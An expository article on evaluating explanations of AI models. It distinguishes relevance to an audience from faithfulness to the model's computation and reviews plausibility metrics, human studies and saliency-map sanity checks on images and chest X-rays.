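# Relevance and Faithfulness in Evaluating Model Explanations

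## What it means for an explanation to be relevant and to be faithful

Explainable AI research tries to tell people why an AI model produced a particular output. Relevance and faithfulness are two separate measures of how good its explanations are. An explanation is relevant to the degree that it gives a particular audience insight into its question, and faithful to the degree that it accurately represents how the model produced its output. A loan applicant, a regulator or an engineer will usually want both, but an explanation may well have only one.

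### Four ways to explain a spam filter

One example of a model is a spam filter, a program that has learned from many old emails how to sort new ones. Its input is one email and its output is the label "spam" or "not spam". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning that bears on a system's output or on the process behind it.

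Suppose the filter has thrown out a message that offers a free cruise in return for bank details. One explanation could give every word a number, called an input weight, that is high for "free" and "cruise" and close to zero for "the". On a photograph, the weights attach to pixels and together make a heat map. Another explanation could offer only the words "free cruise" and "bank details" as the reason, which makes them a rationale (many papers call it a highlight). A third could be ordinary prose, such as "the message promises a prize and asks for financial information". When a language model writes such a sentence about its own answer, the sentence is a self-explanation. Finally, an explanation could describe part of the model's internals, such as a unit that becomes active whenever an email mentions prizes.

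These forms of explanation overlap. Researchers often get a rationale by keeping the words with the highest input weights. They get the weights by masking one word at a time and recording how much the output changes, or by fitting a much simpler model that imitates the real one on similar emails. In the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) also treats the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before answering as a form of explanation.

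Now suppose the filter did not use the wording at all and reacted only to the sender's address. All four explanations would still seem sensible to the mailbox's owner, but they would be false descriptions of how the filter works.

### Accuracy about the model, and insight for whom

The idea of relevance as a separate property owes much to Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*. They start from two stages at which information extracted from a model can go wrong. The model may approximate the world poorly, in which case it lacks predictive accuracy. Or the model may be fine but the explanation may misdescribe what it has learned, in which case the explanation lacks descriptive accuracy, which most later writers call faithfulness.

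A hospital case shows why relevance and faithfulness need separate names. In the preprint *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) retell how a model learned from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict which would die. The researchers had chosen a type of model whose parts a person can inspect, and they found that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. This is medically backwards, but the pattern was real in the data because patients with asthma had received aggressive care that worked. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit first would have given asthma patients low priority. The explanation was faithful because the model had learned that rule, but the rule was dangerous. Phillips and colleagues likewise distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains, so an explanation can be accurate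 even when the decision is bad.

Murdoch and colleagues ask for relevancy in addition to both kinds of accuracy. They call an interpretation relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem", so relevance depends on both the audience and the problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs something different from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race, and the same engineer will need something different again when the problem changes. The paper's main example comes from genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. For example, the patient may care about a single prediction, and the biologist about which genes act together.

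The four interpretations must still be consistent with each other. Murdoch and colleagues mention this important requirement only in a parenthesis. The audience may determine which facts about the model are worth reporting and in how much detail, but not what the facts are. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscience professor who explains one finding to a colleague, to an undergraduate and to friends. The friends hear a much shorter account that leaves out qualifications an expert would want, but it need not be wrong.

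How much each property matters depends on what the explanation is for. A fairness audit needs descriptive accuracy above all, because it examines what the model does. Someone who only wants hints for building a better model can accept a less accurate description, provided the predictions improve.

### Convincing people and describing the model

Researchers who work on language mostly use a different pair of terms, plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complain that many papers conflate the two and that most do not specify which one they test.

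It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Suppose one component makes decisions and a second, trained on justifications that people have written, writes a justification for each decision. The second component will learn to sound like people, but nothing in its training ties what it writes to what the first component did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees such a system's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since an unconvincing one would at least make the judge wary.

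Their guidelines for testing faithfulness rule out three methods that seem natural:

- Human judgment of an explanation's quality does not measure faithfulness. People cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, and if they could they would not need the explanation.
- Human gold labels, meaning answers or annotations that people have supplied as the correct ones, do not measure it either. A model that makes a mistake still arrives at the mistake somehow, and a faithful explanation has to describe that route. Comparison with gold labels rewards the route a person would have taken.
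- User performance does not measure it. People may decide better with explanations merely because the convincing ones tend to appear when the model is right.

They also advise researchers to state which property they are evaluating, and to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim about a model that still needs to be tested.

The ban on human input is probably a little too strong. The preprint by Murdoch and colleagues describes simulation studies in which a researcher invents a simple process, generates data from it, trains a model until its predictions are nearly perfect, and then checks whether the explanations recover the process. Human input is legitimate here because the researcher created the process that the data came from, though near-perfect predictions make it only likely, not certain, that the model learned at least parts of that process. Phillips and colleagues list human evaluation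 among the existing ways to test the accuracy of explanations, and there the ban seems right, because a person who finds a heat map reasonable has only compared it with their own idea of the task.

Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will not match the model on some inputs. A determined critic can therefore always find a counterexample, and by 2020 a good share of the literature reported such counterexamples. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a group of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

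Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, offer one way to measure the degree of faithfulness, by counting how often the model gives the same output to inputs that receive the same explanation. If a model labels one photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should give the same label to other photographs with that explanation. The score depends on the inputs the model receives as well as on the explanation method. For example, an explanation that ignores marsupials may score well when an animal recognizer is used in North America and badly when it is used in Australia.

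An explanation can also be faithful without being relevant. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examine systems in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor gives an answer based only on those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably saw nothing else. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For example, it might pick words from the start of an email for "spam" and from the end for "not spam", and the predictor could then use their position and ignore their meaning. The selected words would still meet the accepted standard for faithfulness, but the reader would learn nothing useful from them.

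Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is "vague and incomplete" on its own. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, agree. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so an explanation has to make a definite claim before it can be faithful. A rationale that only highlights words could mean that the output depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. The explanation's purpose has to determine which claim is at issue. What readers take an explanation to claim helps determine what a test should check, but whether the claim is true depends only on the model.

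### Rival names for the same two things

The terms are not standardized across the literature. Relevance, plausibility and usefulness all concern the audience, but they are not synonyms. Plausibility is one common way to score relevance, and Sun distinguishes it from utility, which is whether an explanation helps a user reach some goal. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, groups coherence and comprehensibility with plausibility because both depend on how well an explanation matches what people expect or what an expert would have chosen.

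*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) proposes that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. The asthma rule is hard to reconcile with this, at least if plausibility means agreement with what experts already believe. The explanation was useful because no doctor would have expected asthma to improve a pneumonia patient's prognosis.

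Faithfulness, fidelity, descriptive accuracy and the NIST report's "explanation accuracy" all refer to how accurately an explanation describes the model. Fidelity also has a narrower use. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a short list of rules, fidelity often means how frequently the small model's decisions match the large model's.

"Correctness" is the term most likely to mislead, because it is used for both relevance and faithfulness. In the everyday sense, a correct explanation gives good reasons for the right answer, as judged by people, which makes correctness part of relevance. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Camburu warns against confusing this sense with faithfulness, because the right argument for a task doesn't depend on what the model did. But *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022),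 a systematic review of the field, uses "correctness" to mean faithfulness and contrasts it with plausibility.

Both terms also have other meanings in the literature. Many papers call an input weight a "relevance score", meaning the relevance of a word or pixel to the model's decision rather than to an audience. A high score is therefore a claim about the model that still needs a faithfulness test. In research on summaries, or on answers that draw on retrieved documents, "faithfulness" usually means agreement with the source document. A summary can be faithful in this sense without revealing anything about how the model wrote it.

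### How researchers score each side

The easiest way to score relevance is to have people rate explanations for clarity, helpfulness or satisfaction. In a second method, annotators mark the words that justify the correct answer, and the score is the overlap between those words and the explanation's. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that this kind of prior knowledge is independent of the model, so the score cannot substitute for a measure of faithfulness. A third method, which takes more effort, measures how well people perform a task when given explanations. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with and without a machine's explanations, so that the researchers could compare their accuracy.

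In their preprint, Murdoch and colleagues rank the evidence for relevance. The strongest is someone using the explanation to solve a real problem. Studies with paid online workers come second. They have a weakness given the definition of relevance, because if an explanation is for biologists, ratings from the general public measure its relevance to the wrong people.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input or the model and observing the effect. They can change the input by, for example, deleting "free cruise" from the email. If those words were the reason for the label, the filter's confidence in "spam" should fall. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual measures for highlighted words, follow this pattern. Researchers can change the model by scrambling some of what it has learned and checking whether the heat map also changes, or by switching off the supposed prize unit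 and checking whether prize emails now get through. Switching off a unit is suited to testing descriptions of internal parts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call such a description faithful when the internal state it describes actually plays the role it attributes to that state in producing the output.

Simulatability tests measure how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. They do not fit neatly under either relevance or faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues place simulatability under meaningfulness, their word for whether the audience understands. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a version of it next to fidelity, because the observer is trying to predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.

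None of these tests directly shows the model's reasoning, and they sometimes disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a report of high faithfulness is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

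## Why a relevance score cannot detect an unfaithful explanation

A relevance score depends on the explanation, the input, the output and the audience. Raters may know the subject well, and they may compare the explanation with reasons that experts have written down, but the score uses no information about the model's computation. Faithfulness depends on whether the explanation matches that computation. So if two models give the same output for different reasons, the same explanation must get the same relevance score for both, even if it is true of only one.

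### Two lenders and one sentence

Suppose two banks use different models to decide on loans. Model A refuses everyone who earns less than $30,000 a year, and model B refuses everyone who lives in district Z. Neither model uses any other information. A woman who earns $22,000 a year and lives in district Z applies to both banks. Both refuse her and tell her that her income was too low. That explanation is true of model A but false of model B.

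A panel of reviewers rating each case would read the application, the decision and the explanation. These are identical in the two cases, so the reviewers would have no basis for rating the explanations differently. Real ratings would vary a little because people are inconsistent, but that variation would carry no information about the models. Adding reviewers or replacing them with lending experts wouldn't help.

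What does help is changing the application and running the models again:

| Application | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $22,000, lives in district Z | Refuses | Refuses |
| Earns $45,000, lives in district Z | Approves | Refuses |
| Earns $22,000, lives elsewhere | Refuses | Approves |

Raising the income reverses A's decision and leaves B's unchanged. The applicant might discover this by taking a second job and applying again. Šekrst and Geld require that a check on an explanation be able to refute it, and the second row of the table can do that. If the reviewers learned of these extra decisions, they would have evidence about faithfulness, but it would come from running the models, not from the quality of the explanation.

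A relevance score can also rank explanations in the wrong order. Suppose the second bank had truthfully said, "you live in district Z." Many reviewers would consider that a bad reason to refuse a loan and rate the true explanation below the false one. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* describes this as a pitfall of every metric that compares explanations with prior knowledge. A faithful explanation looks plausible only when the model's own mechanism is plausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) imagine a language model that predicts epilepsy and cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, when the prediction really depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit. A physician would probably accept the cited reasons without further scrutiny. Relevance scores penalize faithful explanations more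 as the model's real reasons get worse, which is when people most need those explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built such pairs from real language models. They changed the same fact differently in two copies of a model, mostly by adding the false version to the copy's context, so that one copy had Berlin as the capital of France and the other had London. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only to the first.

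The study tested whether seven existing faithfulness metrics could pick the faithful explanation from each pair, using two models and four tasks. No metric did better than chance in every case. The most reliable one, which rewords a model's written reasoning and checks that the answer stays the same, did significantly better than chance in five of eight measurements. The results probably understate the metrics' performance somewhat. Metrics that return only a yes or a no often give both explanations the same verdict, and the study counts a tie as a failure. In one of the four tasks, the models also seem not to have adopted the altered facts. Even so, a metric can take the model's computation into account and do so poorly.

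### What relevance is necessary for

Relevance is necessary for an explanation to be useful, but it is not necessary for an explanation to be faithful. A complete printout of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, leaves nothing out and gets nothing wrong. For a large language model it would run to billions of numbers, and hardly anyone could learn anything from it. (Research on citations separates the properties less cleanly, since a definition of a faithful citation may require it to be correct too.)

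Faithfulness doesn't guarantee relevance either, as the printout shows. In a less extreme example from Agarwal and colleagues, a student asks a language model for the value of 5!, which the model may have memorized. A faithful explanation would then report the memorization, but the student is better off with 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that end users could not understand technical explanations, even algorithmically correct ones, and never said they wanted to understand the mechanics.

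The student, however, is asking about arithmetic, while the loan applicant is asking about the bank's model. When the question is about the model, a false explanation gives no insight into the model, even if people rate the explanation highly. In that case, relevance in the full sense requires some faithfulness, and a high score shows only that the audience believes it has learned something.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) states both that self-explanations can be "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable" and that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". The same distinction helps explain how both can be right. If a language model lists the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis, a doctor can check the list against the patient, and how the model produced it doesn't matter much. But it matters a great deal if the doctor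 treats the list as a report on why the model favored the diagnosis.

Some questions are about the world the model predicts, rather than the model or its task. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) imagines a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon perfectly and whose explanation describes the model faithfully. The paper points out that she still can't tell whether the phenomenon is organized the way the model is, because a differently organized model could have predicted it equally well.

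Plausibility, the most common stand-in for relevance, is not necessary for understanding. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) describes a classifier that tells bees from flies and relies on the flower in the photograph. A heat map over the flower may confuse people. If a line of text says that the highlighted region is a flower, they can follow how the model reached "bee", although an entomologist would not accept the flower as a reason.

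### Perhaps relevance and faithfulness go together anyway

A defender of relevance scores could accept the two-lender argument and still treat the scores as indirect evidence of faithfulness, on the grounds that sensible explanations are usually the true ones. This view has some plausibility, because many models learn from human judgments and may well pick up human reasons along with them.

Jin and colleagues argue against using plausibility as a criterion at all, although it is popular. They cite a review in which 68 of 181 papers that evaluated a new method quantitatively had used it. In their causal diagram, the model and the explanation method together produce the explanation. A faithfulness score compares the explanation with the model, and a plausibility score compares it with what people would say. They conclude that the two scores are independent once the explanation is given.

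This argument proves less than it seems to, because the two scores could still be correlated across many explanations. Its conclusion also requires that nothing else connect human reasons with the model's reasons, which the defender denies.

Nobody can establish that relevance correlates with faithfulness without measuring faithfulness separately. Any correlation found would hold for the models and explanations in that study, but would probably fail for a model that relies on something people don't expect, such as district Z. Training can also weaken the correlation. Agarwal and colleagues note that developers tune language models to produce answers that human raters prefer, which in effect optimizes for plausibility. Rewarding convincing explanations makes them more convincing whether or not they are true.

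Jin and colleagues' data mostly concern trust. They reanalyzed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumors on 25 scans, first alone and then with a model's suggestion and a heat map. Heat maps got an average plausibility rating of 6.45 out of 10 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the model (649 decisions) and 3.82 when it didn't (95 decisions). Some of those surgeons would have agreed with the model anyway, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the heat map.

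In a second analysis, of 16 explanation methods, those with higher average plausibility also produced more "misleading explanations", meaning plausible explanations of wrong predictions. This is partly true by definition, since an explanation must be plausible to count as misleading. A misleading explanation in this sense can also be faithful, so the result is a good reason to worry that explanations will persuade people to accept wrong predictions, but only weak evidence about faithfulness.

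Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took the step-by-step text that two language models wrote while solving easy math problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed when the model wrote it again. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal changed the later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one question about a runner's weekly distance, the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the sentence that stated the length of each sprint. The study covers only one kind of dependence in one kind of text, but in that setting, readers' sense of which sentences were important was a very poor guide to which ones affected the later text.

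In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's judgments of a model follow a measure of faithfulness when they are shown one. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, looked at images with a highlighted region and rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers independently varied whether the region matched what an expert would look at (alignment) and whether a number beside the image, the F-score, indicated that the explanation was very faithful or very unfaithful. They invented both the regions and the scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

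Which group counted as experts depended on the task. The students were the experts at telling male from female monarch butterflies, because the researchers had taught them, but not the doctors, the difference. The doctors were the experts at telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest x-rays. The researchers analyzed only experts who had classified all four images correctly on their own and laypeople who had got all four wrong. The table shows the average change in the trust score, with an asterisk where the change was significant after correction for 36 tests.

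| Change in the explanation | Butterflies: doctors (lay) | Butterflies: students (expert) | X-rays: students (lay) | X-rays: doctors (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned to aligned, high F-score | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Unaligned to aligned, low F-score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| Low to high F-score, aligned | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Low to high F-score, unaligned | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

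Experts judged the explanations by alignment. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats". In a third task, where experts and laypeople had both learned to tell two butterfly species apart, both groups judged by alignment. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople judge by faithfulness, but only one of the four lay comparisons was statistically significant, so the evidence for that part of the finding is weak.

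The study can't show whether real explanations that look right tend to be faithful, because the researchers set the two properties independently. It does suggest that expert approval would be a poor way to find out. The experts could see the faithfulness score and mostly disregarded it, and in ordinary use there is no such score.

### Better decisions with a worthless heat map

Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanations may be a better relevance score than ratings, but it can't detect an unfaithful explanation either. User performance depends on the model's outputs and how people respond to them, so people do better with help from a model that is usually right. But the model could have produced those outputs for any reason.

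Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation unconvincing and stop trusting the model in those cases, so their decisions improve. Yet every explanation is unfaithful, because the highlighted words and marks had no special role in the answer.

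Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about a person who, in each case, either accepts a model's answer or keeps their own. The first is that if the plausibility of the model's explanations is unrelated to whether its answers are right, the pair can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone. For example, if the model is right 85% of the time and the person 75%, someone who accepts half of the model's answers at random is right 80% of the time. Accepting any other proportion at random also gives a weighted average of the two figures. The second theorem is that the pair can be more accurate than either alone if the person accepts right answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones.

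The punctuation system meets that condition perfectly. The user accepts the model's answer in the 85% of cases where it is right and relies on their own judgment in the other 15%. If the user is right in three quarters of those remaining cases, the pair reaches about 96% accuracy. This would be an excellent product, even though its explanations would contain nothing true about how the model works.

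No real system is this extreme, since it would have to detect its own errors. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausibility and correct answers will improve performance.

### Models that agree on every input

The last reply is that it is unclear how two models could have "different reasons" if they gave the same output for every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many faithfulness tests implicitly rely on the "model assumption", which holds that two models reason in the same way if and only if all their predictions match. They report this as a working assumption of the field and do not settle whether it is true.

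Even under the model assumption, relevance scores cannot detect an unfaithful explanation. Models A and B agree about one applicant and disagree about many others, so they count as different under the assumption. But the reviewers rated an explanation of only the decision on which the models agree, and that agreement was enough to make the ratings equal.

The assumption does affect faithfulness testing, and there is good evidence against it. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that even in very simple networks, the weights and internal representations can change continuously while the outputs stay the same. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two small networks, one where signals loop back and one where they pass along a chain. At a chosen delay after the input, the two networks' outputs follow exactly the same probabilities, so no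 number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The same thing happens in networks that nobody designed to be twins. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer. To test a group, they copied its activity from a run on another sequence and checked whether the output changed to match that sequence's answer. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

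It is less clear whether such differences amount to different reasoning. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained networks to do addition on a clock face with 59 hours. Some networks treated the two numbers as angles and added them. Others took the midpoint between the two positions on the circle and worked out which slice of the disc it fell in. These look like two separate procedures, and they produce different patterns of confidence. With the midpoint method, confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are, because numbers on opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the center, where all the slices meet.

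But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both networks implement versions of one abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining several rough clues. They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. If they are right, whether the two networks use the same reasoning depends on the level of description. An explanation at the abstract level could be true of both networks, while one that mentions adding angles would be true of only one.

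The assumption is hard even to apply to language models. As Herrewijnen and colleagues observe, the same model can give different outputs to the same prompt on different runs, so the meaning of "the same predictions" is unclear for one model, let alone two.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions. Their argument assumes that models that make the same decisions reason in the same way. Without that assumption, the correct explanations of the two models may differ, and a simple imitation of a model could match its every decision but still misdescribe how it works.

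Perturbation tests, which change the input and check the output, are still valid, but only for claims about outputs. If "your income was too low" means that a higher income would have changed the decision, it is such a claim, and changing the income is the right way to test it. For any two models that give the same output for every input, the claim is either true of both or false of both. Testing a claim about the steps between input and output, or about what a particular internal unit does, requires recording or altering the model's internals.

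## Heat maps on images: looking right and depending on the model

Anyone can see whether a heat map covers the object in a photograph. If experts have marked the right area in advance, researchers can measure how much the map overlaps it, which gives a relevance score. The best-known faithfulness test for heat maps keeps the photograph the same and damages the model. If a map describes what the model learned, it should change when that learning is removed.

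### From a gradient to a picture

An image classifier takes in pixel values and gives each class, such as "bird" or "dog", a score. The simplest heat map (most papers say "saliency map") is the gradient of one of those scores, ∂S/∂x, where S is the score and x is the image. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. A computer can compute the gradient for every pixel in a single pass backward through the neural network's layers.

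Take a model with two pixels and the score 3x₁ + 0.1x₂. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second, so the first pixel lights up. These numbers are the model's own weights, and anyone who changes the weights changes the map. In a deep network the gradient holds only for tiny changes around one particular image, and the picture tends to be speckled. Researchers have devised several variants:

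- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.
- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients is similar, but it collects gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of position, and stretches the coarse result over the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this by the Guided Backpropagation map.

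A map that traces a bird's outline is convincing because the viewer also recognizes the bird by its outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that highlights sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps. People who see a bird's edges highlighted next to the answer "bird" may well conclude that the model relied on those edges. The paper describes this as a risk of confirmation bias.

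### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back toward the image, and produces a new heat map after every step. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 steps. The researchers also randomized single layers while leaving the rest unchanged.

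The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has memorized its training set and does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't explain anything about how images relate to labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed under both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed even when every weight was random. In one example, the Guided Backpropagation map for a network trained to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with random weights. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps somewhat, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

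With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and pixels still ranked similarly by absolute value. But randomization scrambled the signs almost at once, so the maps no longer distinguished pixels that counted for the answer from pixels that counted against it. Multiplying by the input explains much of why the image stayed visible. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value zero, so they stay zero when multiplied by any gradient, and the digit's shape remains whatever the model does.

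Edges can remain visible for another reason. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units in the surrounding 3 × 3 patch are active. This pattern of active units, and therefore the gradient, is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up even if the weights are random. The paper suggests only tentatively that deep networks behave the same way.

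### Chest X-rays scored both ways

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured both properties on the same maps. They trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and pneumonia on two public sets of chest X-rays and applied eight heat-map methods. Experts had outlined the collapsed areas pixel by pixel and drawn boxes around the pneumonia.

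The overlap score measures how well the map picks out the marked pixels. It combines precision (how much of the highlighted area lies inside the mark) with recall (how much of the mark is highlighted) over all possible cutoffs for what counts as highlighted. A perfect score is 1. The best method on both datasets was XRAI, which divides the image into regions and adds up the importance within each. It scored 0.224 for collapsed lungs and 0.519 for pneumonia. The worst, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.024 and 0.160.

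These scores mean little without a control that shows what a map would score if it carried no information about the model. The researchers averaged all the marked areas from the training and validation images into one mask and used it for every patient. This mask is the same whatever the model or patient, yet it scored 0.142 and 0.465 on the two datasets. XRAI was the only method that significantly beat it on either dataset, so the other seven were not significantly better at finding the disease than a fixed map of where it usually appears. Networks trained to locate the disease scored 0.404 and 0.596.

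For the randomization test, the researchers used SSIM to compare each original map with the map from a fully randomized network. SSIM is an image-similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no common structure. Each method had its own limit, the average similarity between the trained model's maps for randomly paired images. A method passed if randomizing the model changed a map at least as much as switching to another patient would. The table gives each similarity followed by its limit.

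| Method | Overlap with marked collapsed lung, against the average mask | Similarity and limit, collapsed lung | Similarity and limit, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Worse | 0.250, 0.239: fail | 0.173, 0.200: pass |
| SmoothGrad | Worse | 0.565, 0.314: fail | 0.253, 0.315: pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Worse | 0.306, 0.239: fail | 0.230, 0.212: fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Worse | 0.567, 0.501: fail | 0.324, 0.600: pass |
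| Grad-CAM | No clear difference | 0.430, 0.435: pass | 0.369, 0.542: pass |
| XRAI | Better | 0.814, 0.631: fail | 0.723, 0.646: fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | No clear difference | 0.355, 0.359: pass | 0.234, 0.299: pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No clear difference | 0.409, 0.627: pass | 0.494, 0.564: pass |

The method that agreed best with the experts was therefore the one whose maps changed least. On the collapsed-lung images, XRAI maps resembled those from a randomized network (0.814) more than those from a second properly trained network (0.643). One likely reason is that the regions XRAI adds up come from the image, so randomizing the weights doesn't change their shapes.

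Arun and colleagues describe XRAI as invariant to the trained weights, which is too strong. In their own overlap measurements, XRAI did significantly better with trained weights than with random ones on both datasets, so its maps must have depended on something the model had learned. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients both passed the randomization test, but on the pneumonia images their maps overlapped the experts' boxes better when the network's weights were random.

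Several of the passes and failures are also very close. On the collapsed-lung images, the plain gradient failed by 0.011 and Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.004, the reverse of the 2018 result for those two methods. These margins are too small to justify choosing one method over another, though XRAI clearly failed. A shorter study of chest X-rays, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), found that only Grad-CAM maps degraded a great deal under randomization.

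Low overlap is ambiguous too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube, much of which can lie outside the marked area. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and score badly. Cedro and Chlebus's *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested 11 classifiers on chest X-rays and pet photographs and found cases where a model predicted well while almost none of the highlighting fell inside the marked area. The overlap score doesn't show whether such a model used something else in the image or the map misrepresented what the model used.

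Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered the X-rays instead of the weights. They reduced a commercial prototype's accuracy (measured by the area under its ROC curve) by 8.6% without affecting its heat maps. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time, so a radiologist would probably have had no warning from either the image or the map.

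### Faithful maps can fail and noise can pass

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result. If a picture contains nothing but one digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and a map that highlights it is then correct for both. In that case, the similarity of the two maps is not evidence against the method.

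Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map for the trained network had to look different from the map for a random one. In one task, each image placed a photograph from one group of classes (such as an espresso) beside one from another group (such as a baboon), and the correct label always came from the first group. The trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method for explaining a model should depend on that model, but they suspect that this condition is too weak to separate the popular methods.

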